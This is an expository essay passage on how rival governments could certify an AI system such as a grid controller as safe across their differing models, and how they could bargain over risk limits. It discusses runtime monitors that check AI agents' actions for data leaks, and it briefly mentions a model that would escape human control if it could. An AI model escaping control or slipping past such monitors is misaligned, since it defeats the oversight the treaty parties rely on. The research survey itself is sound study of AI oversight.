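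Step-by-step checking relies on *rectangularity*. A set of models is rectangular if any transition probabilities it allows in one state can be combined with any it allows in the others, just as any width within a rectangle can go with any height. The set containing only A's and B's models is not rectangular, because each model combines a high probability at one step with a low one at the other. Worst-case value iteration picks the worst distribution separately in each state, so it treats the set as though it also contained the 20%-and-20% model. Grand-Clément proves that the step-by-step method gives the right answer for all rewards and starting points only if the convex hull of the set of models is rectangular.

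The rectangular check can only overstate the worst-case risk, because it adds models to the parties' own. A policy that passes it is therefore safe in each party's model too. A treaty body could run this check first and prove safety separately in each party's model if the policy fails. Policies will fail the check more often in longer models. Suppose A gives four safeguards failure rates of 20%, 5%, 20% and 5%, and B gives them 5%, 20%, 5% and 20%. Each government then puts the risk of all four failing at 0.01%, while the rectangular check gives 0.16%.

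The stricter figure can be the right one, for example when a hacker adapts to each new situation and can make the worst choice at every step. But if the uncertainty is about one fixed fact, such as how often operators ignore warnings, the stricter figure is too pessimistic, because a rectangular set lets operators be careless in the states where that is most dangerous and careful everywhere else.

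Giving up rectangularity can make checking much harder. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that for a common type of rectangular set, a computer can test a simple policy against a threshold in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the model. Without rectangularity, the problem can be NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Grand-Clément presents a proof that relates the check to the problem of finding a route that visits every point on a map exactly once. The difficulty arises when constraints link the probabilities in different states. It doesn't affect a short list of models, which the parties can check one at a time.

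*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) gives a method for unknown quantities that can take any value in a range. It makes the unknown quantity part of the state, so that one certificate covers every value. For A and B, such a certificate would have two entries for the state after a fault, 5% if A's model is right and 20% if B's is, and both would lead to 1% at the start. A certificate with only one entry for that state would need 20% there, which would lead to 4% at the start. Mallik and Žikelić have tried their prototype only on random walks. Their method also lets the policy depend on the unknown quantity. A treaty can't permit that when nobody knows whose model is right, so the parties would have to fix the policy first and use the method only to check it.

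### Finding one policy for every model

A policy that passes in A's model may fail in B's, so the parties need one that passes in both. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) introduced a framework for this problem, in which several models share the same states but differ in their transition probabilities. A single policy must succeed in all of them, with no input identifying which model applies.

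The policy can learn which environment it is in as it acts. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) describe a 52-card deck with one card missing. A player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like before naming the missing card. Each possible missing card is a different environment, but a player who waits until they have seen 51 different cards wins with probability 1 in all of them. If the deck instead has one duplicate card added, the player can name the card that has turned up most often. By looking more times, they can bring their chance of winning as close to 1 as they like, but it never reaches 1.

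A policy can sometimes pass in two governments' models even when the governments disagree about what works. Suppose A is sure that only the first of two procedures will restart the grid after a blackout, and B is sure that only the second will. Neither procedure passes in both models, but a policy that tries one on a small test line and then uses whichever works can, if a failed test does no harm. Grand-Clément analyses a repeated choice of this kind. The best policy without memory succeeds half the time in every round, while a policy that remembers the first result succeeds half the time in the first round and always in later rounds.

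Finding such policies is difficult in general. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues show that for a fixed number of models, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether some policy gets arbitrarily close to certain success. If the number of models can grow, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A limit such as 1.5% is harder to handle, because certain success may be impossible. Even with two models and no repeated states, deciding approximately whether any policy meets a given threshold is NP-hard.

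The policies can also be large. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) describes cases in which 20 models require a policy with at least 1,024 memory states, and 40 models require more than a million. The checker must examine every combination of world state and memory state, so the certificate grows too.

A and B might also agree on how the world works but disagree about what a monitor will show. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) covers models that differ in their observations. For such models, finding a policy that uses only the time and the latest observation is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

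These results are less discouraging for a treaty than they sound. They describe worst cases and apply mostly to the search, which the parties can leave to a powerful AI system they don't trust. If the system finds nothing, the parties lose time but take no additional risk.

### Models with different variables

Multiple-environment models assume that the parties use the same states, but real governments probably won't. A's model might track the temperature of each transformer and the length of operators' shifts, while B's tracks electricity prices and the weather.

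With separate proofs, the parties don't have to translate their whole models into shared terms. A policy responds only to what it has observed and done, so each model only needs to predict what the sensors will report after any sequence of actions and identify which runs count as serious harm. The parties must agree on the sensor readings, the available actions, the time between decisions and the definition of harm, but everything else can stay in each party's own terms.

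A party's model may lack the detail needed to evaluate a policy. Suppose the policy shuts down a transformer at 90 degrees, but B's model records only whether the temperature is above 80. B puts the risk without any shutdowns at 2%. Its model can't predict how often a shutdown at 90 degrees would come in time, so in the worst case it never does, and the risk remains 2%. If B's engineers can establish that the shutdown would prevent harm in at least half of the cases where it would otherwise occur, the worst-case risk falls to 1% and the policy passes. A may have the data to settle this, but B would then be relying on A's evidence.

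A single merged model needs much more translation. The modellers have to specify how prices and shift lengths vary together, and both governments may have no opinion about that.

### When the truth lies outside every set

The main objection to the method is that every party may be wrong. A proof that holds for every model in the hull covers the parties' disagreements but not the mistakes they share. Aryal and colleagues argue that no usable set of models can contain a complete description of the real world, which includes the AI system itself and other systems at least as complex.

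A safety proof may also not hold in practice, because the sensors may misreport the state of the grid or the installed software may differ from the policy that the parties checked. If the parties publish the policy so that everyone can check it, attackers can study it too. A set that lets nature choose the worst action at each step covers only the kinds of attack that somebody put in the model.

Another of Grand-Clément's exercises helps quantify the problem. If a method for building a set from data captures the true model 99% of the time, a guarantee based on that set holds at least 99% of the time. For the grid controller, the risk is up to 1% if the set contains the true model, and there is a 1% chance that it doesn't. The total risk could therefore reach 1.99%, which is over the limit. To stay within the limit, the chance that the set misses the true model would have to be no more than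 about 0.5%.

A proof that covers both governments' sets of models can be much stronger than a proof that covers only one. If each set omits the true model 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both omit it only 0.01% of the time. But if A and B built their models from the same incident reports, both sets may omit it together 1% of the time. Rivals with separate data and scientists are less likely to make the same mistakes than allies who share everything, though even rivals learn most of what they know about power grids from the same textbooks.

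One reply is to widen the sets. Suppose the parties allow a 0.1% chance at each step that anything at all happens, including immediate disaster. A's worst case for the grid controller rises from 1% to about 1.12%, and the controller still passes. If they allow 1% per step, the worst case is about 2.18%, and the controller fails. The main difficulty is long runs. To keep a year of daily decisions within the remaining margin of half a percentage point, the parties could allow only about a one-in-73,000 chance of a surprise each day, and it's hard to see what evidence could justify such a small figure.

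Wider sets can also complicate the proof. Bahmani and colleagues distinguish models in which every transition is definitely possible or definitely impossible from models in which nature can make some transitions impossible. Ordinary methods work for the first kind, even for elaborate specifications such as requiring that operators regain control after every alarm. The second kind requires methods designed for games against an opponent. A government that isn't sure whether some route to recovery exists will have a model of the second kind.

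A second reply is runtime monitoring, in which the operators compare what happens with what the models predicted. Suppose every distribution in both governments' sets puts the probability of a minor fault at no more than 2% a day, independently of other days. The probability of nine or more faults in 100 days is then at most about 0.02%, so if nine occur, both governments are probably wrong about something. Monitoring works for errors that show up in small ways first, but it doesn't protect against a catastrophe that arrives without warning.

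A monitor can also calculate the risk of each action before allowing it, but the calculation usually depends on how the possible failures are related. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, built a monitor that doesn't need this information. In their example, an AI agent removes confidential material from one file, combines the result with a second file and sends it to an outside company. The first file is confidential with probability 90%, the removal tool fails with probability 10%, and the second file is confidential with probability 20%. If these are independent, the probability of a leak is 27.2%. But the tool might fail only on confidential files, and the second file might be confidential only when the first one is not leaked. The probability could then be as high as 10% plus 20%, or 30%. A monitor that assumes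 independence and blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would allow the transfer.

The work needed to calculate the exact worst case grows exponentially with the number of events. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that tracks only pairs of events and never underestimates the risk. On a set of command-line tasks with a 20% threshold, their monitor blocked every action it should have and no others, taking about a fifth of a second on average. A method that assumed independence and used the highest probability for each input caught about 96% of the dangerous actions at the same threshold and 83% at a 50% threshold. The researchers left out larger tasks, for which they couldn't calculate the correct answer.

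The same reasoning applies to the grid controller. A's figure of 1% assumes that operators fail 5% of the time after a fault has already got past the protection. If A's engineers had measured only the operators' overall failure rate, the operators might fail precisely when the protection does, and the risk could be as high as 5%. B would face the same problem. Both governments would then have to reject a controller they had accepted, or gather better evidence about how the failures are linked.

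Bounds of this kind weaken over long runs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that the upper bound can drift to 100% even when each initial probability is tiny. Their method avoids the questionable assumption of independence, but it still needs a model. Somebody must describe in advance what each tool does, which is impossible for an agent that writes its own programs. The method also assumes that attackers can't change how often the tools fail.

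A third reply is to prepare a backup policy, such as returning control to human operators, for when the monitor raises an alarm. The backup can be much simpler than the main policy, so the parties may be able to prove it safe under a far wider set of models. If there is a 2% chance that the truth lies outside every party's set, and the backup prevents harm in 90% of those cases, model error adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk instead of 2.

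But the 90% is also a model's estimate, and it applies to situations in which the parties' models have just failed. The backup also has to work from whatever state the grid is in when the alarm sounds. If the operators have lost practice because the AI system has run the grid for years, handing control back to them may be the most dangerous step. A and B might also disagree about how dangerous it is, so the backup needs a certificate from each of them.

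## Bargaining over the safety specification

The certificates described so far take the safety specification as given. Governments A and B still have to decide what the AI system may do, what counts as serious harm and how probable that harm is allowed to be. They can disagree about these questions even if they agree on every fact. Dalrymple's 2022 draft uses a bargaining solver to settle such disputes but does not specify which rule the solver should apply. Economists have proposed several rules, but the choice between them often matters less than what each government can expect if the talks fail.

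### Nash's solution

The best-known rule comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). The *feasible set* contains every pair of utilities (a, b) that A and B could reach by agreement, and the *disagreement point* (d₁, d₂) is the pair they get if they don't agree. Nash measures utility so that a lottery's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. This leaves each party free to choose the unit and zero of its utility scale. He also assumes that the feasible set is convex, bounded and includes its boundary.

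He then asks what a reasonable agreement must look like, and settles on four conditions:

- *Pareto optimality*: no other agreement would be better for both parties.
- *Symmetry*: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the unit or zero of one party's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change their choice.

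Only one rule meets all four. Among the points where neither party does worse than at the disagreement point, it picks the one that maximises

(a − d₁)(b − d₂)

Suppose A and B must decide what share of tasks their joint system may do, from x = 0 (none) to x = 1 (all). A wants automation, so a share x is worth x to A. B mainly wants a treaty that stops A from building a system alone, and dislikes each extra task more than the last, so a share x is worth 1 − x² to B. If they fail to agree, both get 0. Nash's rule maximises the product x(1 − x²), whose slope, 1 − 3x², is zero when x is 1/√3, or about 0.58. A then gets 0.58 and B gets 0.67.

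Rescaling the utilities so that each party gains 1 at this point shows why the four conditions select it. No feasible pair of gains can then add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave that pair a small probability and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product above 1, which is the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no pair adds up to more than 2. In that larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality require (1, 1). Returning to the original set removes only options that the parties would not have chosen, so the solution is still (1, 1).

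### Two rival rules

Independence of irrelevant alternatives can produce odd results when new options appear. Suppose the best compromise is worth 0.75 to each government, and they could also choose an option worth 1 to A and 0 to B, one worth 0 to A and 1 to B, or any lottery over the three. Nash's rule picks the compromise. Engineers then invent a safeguard that adds an option worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B. For any given payoff to A, the most B could receive is now at least as high as before. Yet Nash's rule now picks the new option, which lowers B's payoff from 0.75 to 0.7 and would give B a reason to oppose the safeguard.

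Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that avoids this by giving each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could make. With the new safeguard, both governments get about 0.77. The rule replaces independence with *monotonicity*, which requires that B not lose if, for each possible payoff to A, the most B could get rises or stays the same. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, records that under Nash's other conditions, only Nash's solution has independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's has monotonicity, so no rule can have both.

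In the example about tasks, each government could gain at most 1, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule requires x = 1 − x², which gives x ≈ 0.62. But B could exploit this rule too. If B first persuades A to ban any x above 0.7, A's largest possible gain falls to 0.7 and the rule lowers x to 0.51, although 0.62 is still allowed. The ban would not change x under Nash's rule.

The *egalitarian* solution gives both parties the same absolute gain. Here it also gives x = 0.62, with or without the ban. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) showed that, under some weak additional axioms, egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones for a broad class of games with any number of players. However, they are not scale invariant. If B doubled all its utility numbers, the egalitarian x would rise to 0.78. The governments would therefore need a common unit for A's automation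 and B's security, and each would argue for the unit that suited it.

*Compromise by "multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) offers a procedure that rivals could follow without a solver. The two sides take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose, and in equilibrium they reach an efficient compromise. The compromise still depends on a common scale for the two sides' preferences.

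Symmetry is also disputed. Nash defends it as an expression of equal bargaining skill, while Schelling (1980) argues in an appendix for abandoning it in game theory. A treaty with many signatories also needs rules for more than two parties. Nash's product extends easily, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule needed some changes, which Imai (1983) made in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*.

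### When the alternative is an AI race

Suppose that A would race to build its own system if there were no treaty, and that racing is worth 0.3 to A and still 0 to B. Nash's rule then maximises (x − 0.3)(1 − x²), which gives x ≈ 0.69.

| Rule | x if disagreement is worth 0 to both | x if it is worth 0.3 to A |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Egalitarian | 0.62 | 0.74 |

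Every rule gives A more. *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point* (Lahiri 1988) treats this as a property that a good solution should have, which seems right when the parties are bargaining over the price of a house. It is harder to defend for a safety specification. Suppose both governments put the probability of serious harm at 3x%. A's willingness to race then raises the risk they agree to from about 1.7% to 2.1%, although the system is no safer. The formula uses only utilities, so A's 0.3 has the same effect whether it comes from a strong domestic industry or from indifference to accidents abroad.

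Fear of a race has the same effect. If racing is worth 0 to A but −1 to B, because B expects a disaster, Nash's rule gives x ≈ 0.82 and a risk of 2.4%. The government that worries most about catastrophe would lose the most if bargaining failed, so it ends up with the loosest specification.

Nash excluded such cases in 1950 by assuming that neither side could affect the other's well-being without its consent. A race between AI developers breaks that assumption. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure among companies to match a competitor that adopts weaker conditions for triggering its safeguards.

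*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to negotiators who can make threats. Each first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and those commitments set the disagreement point. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies compromise between agents who cannot communicate, shows that this can leave a party worse off than having no negotiation. For example, if A would get 0 and B would get 0.5 when they leave each other alone, Nash's rule with that disagreement point gives x ≈ 0.41 and leaves B with 0.83. If A can instead commit to an aggressive race that would leave A with −0.1 and B with −1, the bargain moves to x ≈ 0.78. B then gets 0.39, less than the 0.5 it would have had without negotiations.

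This assumes that B believes A would carry out a threat that also hurts A. B might not believe this, and it could also try to become less vulnerable before talks begin. There is also some pressure in the other direction, since in a model by the economist Rasmusen, the party with the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents a model in which the parties take turns making offers and the more patient one does better. A government that thinks its rival is about to overtake it can't be patient, which weakens its position in this kind of bargaining.

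With more than two signatories, some of them may do better by leaving and making their own pact. Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution doesn't always prevent this, and that cooperation between two parties can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

### Finding the bargain among policies

For an AI system, the options are policies, and a party's utility is the expected reward that a policy earns it. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a framework for decisions with several stakeholders, writes Nash's rule as a choice of the action a that maximises the product, over all parties i, of

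E(Rᵢ(a)) − dᵢ

where Rᵢ(a) is party i's reward from the action. The other rules need only a different formula. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* puts it, the choice between them is a choice of axiom and not of optimiser.

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the expected value of a single reward, whereas Nash's solution maximises a product of several expected values. Treutlein shows that to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, all parties must maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. In Nash's solution, each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain. For the range of tasks, A's weight is 1/0.577, or about 1.73, and B's is 1/0.667, or 1.5. The sum 1.73x + 1.5(1 − x²) is largest at x ≈ 0.58, which is Nash's solution. A solver can therefore train a policy on one set of weights, measure each party's gain, adjust the weights slightly and repeat until each weight equals 1 divided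 by that party's gain. Treutlein argues against the simpler method of fixing the weights in advance, for instance by rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same spread, because it can leave a party worse off than it would be without an agreement.

*Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that the feasible set also has to be convex for Nash's solution to be unique. Allowing lotteries over policies makes it convex. In the earlier example of two one-sided policies and a compromise worth 3 to each government, Nash's rule without lotteries picks the compromise, whose product is 9. A coin toss between the one-sided policies is worth 5 to each, for a product of 25. Similarly, *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that trained systems can often reach fairer outcomes by acting at random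 than any deterministic policy can. For bargainers who can't or won't use random devices, Tesfatsion's *Pure Strategy Nash Bargaining Solutions* develops a version of the theory that doesn't require convexity.

### Bargaining by the worst case

A government with a credal set has no single expected utility to put into the formula, but it could use its lower expectation, which is the lowest expected utility across the set. Nash's product still makes sense, because changing the unit of utility multiplies the lower expectation by the same factor.

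A lottery between two policies can have a better worst case than either policy alone. Suppose one policy is worth 10 to A if the next crisis is a drought and 0 if it is a flood, and another policy is the reverse. If A has no idea which crisis is coming, each policy has a worst case of 0. A fair coin toss between them has an expected value of 5 to A in either crisis, so its worst case is 5. This advantage disappears if an enemy can see how the coin landed before deciding which crisis to cause.

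A cautious government also weakens its own position if it is unsure how a race would turn out. If A thinks racing could be worth anything from −0.3 to 0.3, its worst-case disagreement payoff is −0.3 and Nash's rule gives x ≈ 0.49. If A used the midpoint instead, it would get 0.58.

The solver may even assign a government a gain that the government itself doubts. Suppose that under one of A's distributions the treaty is worth 50 and a race is worth 60, and under another the treaty is worth 40 and a race 20. The worst cases are 40 for the treaty and 20 for the race, so the solver records a gain of 20 for A. But if the first distribution is right, A loses 10 by signing. A government that insisted on gaining under every distribution it finds credible would refuse. The solver calculates each party's gain from that party's own beliefs, so the bargain may depend on predictions that cannot all be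 true.

### Looking for something everyone accepts

Under any of these rules, a government can accept more risk in return for something else it wants. A fixed limit on acceptable risk prevents this. If the probability of harm is 3x% and neither government will accept more than 1.5%, then x cannot exceed 0.5. Nash's rule now picks 0.5 whether racing is worth 0 or 0.3 to A, so A can no longer use its outside option to get a riskier system.

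Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, which ARIA helped to fund, drop the search for the best bargain and ask only whether some option is good enough for everyone. There are n parties and m options. Party i gives option j a utility uᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 and has a minimum standard τᵢ. It accepts a lottery that picks option j with probability xⱼ if

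Σ xⱼuᵢⱼ ≥ τᵢ

The organiser knows none of these numbers and can only propose a lottery to a party, which answers yes or no. This matches how governments behave more closely than a full table of utilities would, and it avoids comparing one party's utility with another's.

In their example, three parties consider three options:

| Party | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Lottery (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) |
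|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option passes, because the second party rejects option 1, the third rejects option 2 and the first rejects option 3. But all three parties accept a lottery that picks options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%. Every lottery that passes includes all three options.

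In the simplest method, the organiser proposes a lottery and asks each party in turn whether it accepts. When a party refuses, the organiser works out exactly which lotteries that party would accept, then proposes a new one that satisfies every party studied so far. To study a party, the organiser offers it each option alone, then finds the probabilities at which a mixture of an accepted option and a rejected one becomes acceptable. The third party, for instance, accepts a mixture of options 2 and 3 only if option 3 has a probability of at least 12.5%. If all utilities and minimum standards are multiples of 0.1, the organiser can find that figure with eight questions by halving the range each time.

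If the numbers are multiples of ε, the procedure takes at most n² + nm log(1/ε) questions, up to a constant factor. A randomised version studies only about m³ log n parties on average, which helps when there are many parties and few options. Choo and colleagues also prove that if an acceptable lottery exists, the organiser must question every party at least once, whatever method it uses, because a party it hasn't asked might reject everything. They also show that if the numbers could be arbitrarily precise, no finite series of yes-or-no questions would always be enough.

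When no lottery satisfies every party, the method can prove it without asking any more questions. It identifies a group of at most m parties, where m is the number of specifications, whose demands no lottery can satisfy together. If fifty governments were considering three specifications, a group of three or fewer would be enough to prove the deadlock. Negotiators would then know whose objections a new option must meet. Choo and colleagues recommend looking for such an option, for example by adding safeguards. The organiser could instead settle for the lottery that satisfies the most parties, but finding it is NP-hard even if the organiser knows everybody's utilities.

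All this assumes that the parties answer honestly, which a government hoping for better terms may not do.

### Would a state accept a lottery over safety rules?

The lottery in this example looks less attractive if the governments draw one option and keep it. Option 2, which has a 60% chance of being drawn, gives the third party 0.2, below its minimum of 0.3. Options 1 and 3 each give two parties less than their minimums. Whatever the draw, at least one government ends up with a rule it would have rejected, and it will be under pressure at home to withdraw, even if it accepted the lottery sincerely.

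In the less dramatic lottery that Choo and colleagues have in mind, an operator sends, say, 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a robust fallback. Over thousands of requests, each party gets close to the average it agreed to. This works well for delays, costs and small errors, but it is less convincing for catastrophes, because a model that would escape human control if it could may need only one request to do so. Even sending it only a tenth of the traffic might barely reduce that danger.

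The specification must also state whether its limit applies before or after a lottery between systems is drawn. A coin toss between a system with a 2.8% risk of serious harm and one with a 0.2% risk has an overall risk of 1.5%, so it passes if the limit applies before the toss. After the toss, the governments have an even chance of running a system at nearly twice the limit. If every system in the lottery has to pass by itself, randomising no longer helps to meet the limit, though the governments could still use it to share gains. I expect most states would agree to a draw between options they had each already approved, but would refuse one in which losing means living under a rule they consider unsafe.

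### Choosing a single number

To set a numerical limit, each government could name the highest probability of serious harm it would accept, and the limit would be the median. Suppose five governments name 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 6%. The median is 1.5% and the average is 2.2%. If the last government had named 20% instead, the average would have risen to 5%, but the median would still be 1.5%. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests median-based procedures for such thresholds. It leaves open how to choose a threshold together with what it measures, and A and B would have to settle both.

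The median's weakness is that it is looser than two of the five governments can accept. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), also funded by ARIA, studies rules that approve every option with enough support. If half the governments must approve, any limit up to the median of 1.5% passes. If all five must approve, no limit above 0.5% passes.

Between these extremes, Dong and colleagues give minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and the share of options they all prefer to it is more than 1 minus the group's share of the voters. If twenty governments are considering ten specifications, five that agree with one another can block the two they like least, but one acting alone can't block any. In tests on 319 sets of AI-written answers to ethical questions, simple majority approval let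 through 50 answers that a minority should have been able to block, and the proportional veto let through 52 that fewer than half the voters approved. A modified version that strengthens the veto against unpopular options avoided both problems.

Such rules might suit later amendments to a treaty, but they don't give a government a reason to sign the treaty, since they could bind it to a limit it rejects.

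Anterola and colleagues propose a more modest arrangement, in which AI companies share a minimum standard and a way of measuring it, but any company may exceed the minimum. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they measure expected harm as the number of attempts, times the probability that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. For example, 1,000 attacks a year with a 2% success rate and damage of $5 million per success cause an expected $100 million of harm a year. If an AI model raised the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm would be $225 million, and the model would account for the extra $125 million.

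A common measure is needed because the companies' present thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its on the harm that would follow, so the same model can cross one company's threshold and not the other's. Anterola and colleagues describe their own figures for cyberattacks as illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to set any number. This matters for A and B because their 1.5% limit assumes that somebody can estimate the risk. A minimum standard also works best when each party runs its own system. A and B would share one system, so the government that wanted a stricter limit would have to get the other to agree or accept the looser limit.

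Setting a separate limit for each hazard can also allow too much total risk. A system with a 1% risk from each of three independent hazards has a total risk of almost 3%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that methods for judging total risk are underdeveloped for advanced AI, and that companies often leave out the safety margins that regulators ask for.

### Should the limit be for sale?

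The people most exposed to an AI disaster may live in countries that never joined the talks. When A and B accept a higher risk in exchange for other benefits, they are partly trading away other people's safety. This seems the strongest reason to keep the limit out of the bargain. A limit that negotiators reopen whenever one of them wants something would also be easy to weaken. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a similar problem, arguing that because society has never settled how much risk from AI it will tolerate, developers can use the language of safety engineering to claim compliance with thresholds that nobody can verify.

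Somebody has to choose the limit, so fixing it doesn't make it neutral. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to report who defines each safety constraint and whether it suppresses some groups' views more than others'. A strict limit can also be dangerous if it prevents an agreement. Suppose racing is worth 0.6 to A, and both governments think a race carries a 10% risk of serious harm. With x capped at 0.5, A does better by racing than by agreeing. Without the cap, Nash's rule gives x ≈ 0.81 and a risk of about 2.4%, which is still bad but far lower than 10%.

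Payments between the parties may solve this problem. Nash showed that when utility is roughly proportional to money, the parties should choose the option that maximizes their total gain and use payments to share that gain equally. Suppose one unit of utility is worth the same amount of money to A and B. The total, x + 1 − x², is largest at x = 0.5, which is just within the 1.5% limit. At that point A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.75. If B then pays A 0.425, A ends up with 0.925 and B with 0.325, so each is 0.325 better off than in a race. B is still paying for A's willingness to race, which A may be tempted to exaggerate, but compensating A this way does not require anyone outside the treaty to bear a higher risk.

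## When the parties differ in both beliefs and values

A bargaining solver that calculates each government's gain from that government's own beliefs can choose a policy that is certain to leave the governments worse off in total. Suppose the joint AI system manages a river that A and B share. A thinks there is a 90% chance that next summer will be dry, and B thinks there is a 10% chance. Under one policy, A gains 10 and B loses 12 if the summer is dry, while B gains 10 and A loses 12 if it is wet. A's expected gain is

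0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8

and B's is the same. But whatever the weather, together they lose 2.

Suppose the only other option is a plain sharing plan worth 5 to each government. The Nash bargaining solution picks the bet, because the product of the two governments' expected gains is about 61 for the bet and 25 for the plan. Any rule that requires Pareto optimality would also pick the bet, since both governments expect more from it. A solver that searches millions of policies for higher expected gains will find bets like this wherever the governments' forecasts differ, and larger stakes will score better than smaller ones. The safety limit doesn't prevent this unless the losses count as serious harm.

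### Harsanyi's theorem

If A and B had the same forecasts, a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 would tell them how to combine their goals. Suppose that each party ranks lotteries by expected utility and that a treaty body acting for them does the same. Suppose also that whenever every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the body. Then, apart from a constant, the body's utility must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities:

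W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Slightly stronger conditions make the weights positive. The parties then have only the weights left to negotiate.

Under the second condition, the body's valuation of a lottery can depend only on the parties' expected utilities. A fair coin toss between lotteries L and M gives each party the average of its utilities from L and M, so the body's utility from the toss must also be the average of its utilities from L and M. The same holds for biased coins, with weighted averages, and only a weighted sum of the parties' utilities plus a constant preserves all of these averages.

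The argument needs a coin whose bias everyone agrees on. If A thinks the toss will almost certainly produce L and B thinks it will almost certainly produce M, they don't face the same mixture of L and M. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out that Harsanyi's framework therefore covers differences in taste but not in belief. They consider this restrictive, because people who all want peace and prosperity still disagree about how to get them.

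### Why the body cannot merge beliefs and values separately

The obvious extension is for the body to merge the parties' probabilities and utilities separately and then maximise expected utility, but this can lead it to reject a policy that both governments want. With equal weights, it would put the probability of a dry summer at 50% and value the river bet at −2, so it would reject the bet.

Choosing different weights doesn't solve the problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser's *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979) assumes that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. It also assumes that merging respects unanimous beliefs and that the group's decisions are always Pareto optimal. It proves that the group must then adopt one member's beliefs outright.

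A simple case is a body whose utility is a weighted sum of the two governments' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Consider a package of two bets. A gains 11 if the summer is dry and loses 89 if it is wet, while B gains 11 if it is wet and loses 89 if it is dry. Each government expects to gain 1. If the body's probability of a dry summer is q, it values A's bet at 100q − 89 and B's at 11 − 100q. Both values are negative for every q between 11% and 89%, so the body rejects the package whatever positive weights it gives the two governments. Bets at odds closer to the governments' own beliefs extend this result to every q between 10% and 90%.

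If the body adopted A's 90% exactly, it would value A's bet at 1 and B's at −79. A would still want its bet even if it were a thousandth of the size, so the body would have to reject some package of this kind unless it gave B's utility no weight. To respect every preference the governments share, the body must take both its beliefs and its values from the same government.

Hylland and Zeckhauser's result applies to procedures that must work for any parties. In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish found that the problem arises even for a single pair. If two people differ in both probabilities and utilities, the only expected-utility rankings that respect all their shared strict preferences are their own. Levi's compromises between two opinions are therefore unavailable when the parties' values also differ.

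Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) studies groups of any size in statistician Leonard Savage's framework, in which a person's choices among actions reveal both a probability and a utility. If the group must follow unanimous strict preferences, one party dictates its preferences. If it must also respect unanimous indifference, and side with anyone who has a strict preference when nobody else objects, no solution exists. Both results require technical conditions that keep the parties' beliefs and values sufficiently independent of one another. The results might not apply to a large alliance whose members' views overlap, but they probably apply to two rivals.

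### Agreement for contradictory reasons

The body can avoid these results if it doesn't have to follow every unanimous preference. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin argues that it should not have to. He calls agreement spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons.

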